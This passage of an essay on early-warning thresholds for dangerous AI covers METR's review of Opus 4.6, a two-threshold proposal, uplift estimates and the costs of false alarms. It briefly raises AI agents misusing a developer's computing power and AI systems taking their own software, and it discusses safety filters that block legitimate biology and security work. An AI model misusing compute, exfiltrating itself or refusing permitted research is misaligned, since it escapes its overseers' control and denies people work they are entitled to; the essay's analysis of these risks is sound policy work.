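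METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from use arrives only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the next model. For earlier warning, METR recommended tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given performance). Six months later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people still supplied the research judgment, a situation much like the one its review had described.

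Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, which came from a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should still understand how its models are trained and tested, and it should be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power.

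One can roughly check whether a company meets this definition. If AI makes each researcher U times as productive, giving it up reduces the effective workforce to 1/U of its size, while the layoffs reduce it to half, so the company is over the threshold when U exceeds 2. Kwa's overall guess of U for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5, and a more pessimistic version of the calculation gave 1.8 to 2.1. Anthropic was therefore probably near the first threshold by mid-2026, and may have passed it. If the protections take two years to prepare, work on them should have started in mid-2024, before the paper came out.

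The second threshold is the point at which AI agents could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and limited computing power. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before then, developers should be reporting new risks to their governments promptly, and should have security strong enough to stop well-funded thieves and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

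The paper offers no specific measurement for the second threshold, because it is hard to predict whether a period of rapid improvement will continue or level off. It calls both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". That description is reasonable for the second, which models may never reach, but the first is concrete enough to serve as a trigger. A company could calculate it from records it already keeps.

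### The costs of sounding early

Early thresholds produce false alarms. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags all of these along with 20% of the harmless ones. Only about a fifth of the alarms would be genuine. The alarms may still justify safeguards that cost less than a fifth of the harm they would prevent, but people who see about four false alarms for every real one may stop taking them seriously.

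The virology scores of 2025 may have been a false alarm of this kind, given the null result of the laboratory trial. Hacking tests on undefended networks can also overstate danger. Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass even a limit eval without being able to cause the harm being tested for, because real conditions differ from a controlled test.

The burden of safeguards falls largely on people doing legitimate work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model. Some of those scientists probably used it only to edit their text, but a filter that blocks questions about viruses would also block some of their research. Restricting the use of models to find security flaws can keep volunteers from repairing their own software. Karnofsky argues that a ban on political uses of persuasion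 would leave the most persuasive models to people willing to break the rules.

These objections are strong against attaching burdensome restrictions to an early warning threshold, but much weaker against having one. An early threshold can trigger steps that hardly affect users, such as commissioning a trial, improving security against theft and building classifiers without switching them on. A later threshold, backed by better evidence, can trigger limits on what customers may do. OpenAI's framework already works partly this way.

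Open-weight models are a harder problem, because one developer's threshold doesn't bind another. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in hacking, so restricting a closed model delays the spread of its skills by about that long. The EU code exempts developers from its security commitment for models weaker than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it also means that one careless release can lower the requirements for other companies.

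Where open models are close behind the leading models, an alarm also has to trigger preparations outside the AI companies. For biology, Karnofsky mentions tighter control over access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis. For hacking, the main task is to repair software before open models catch up. Six or seven months is not long for that, given how slowly open-source software has been repaired so far.
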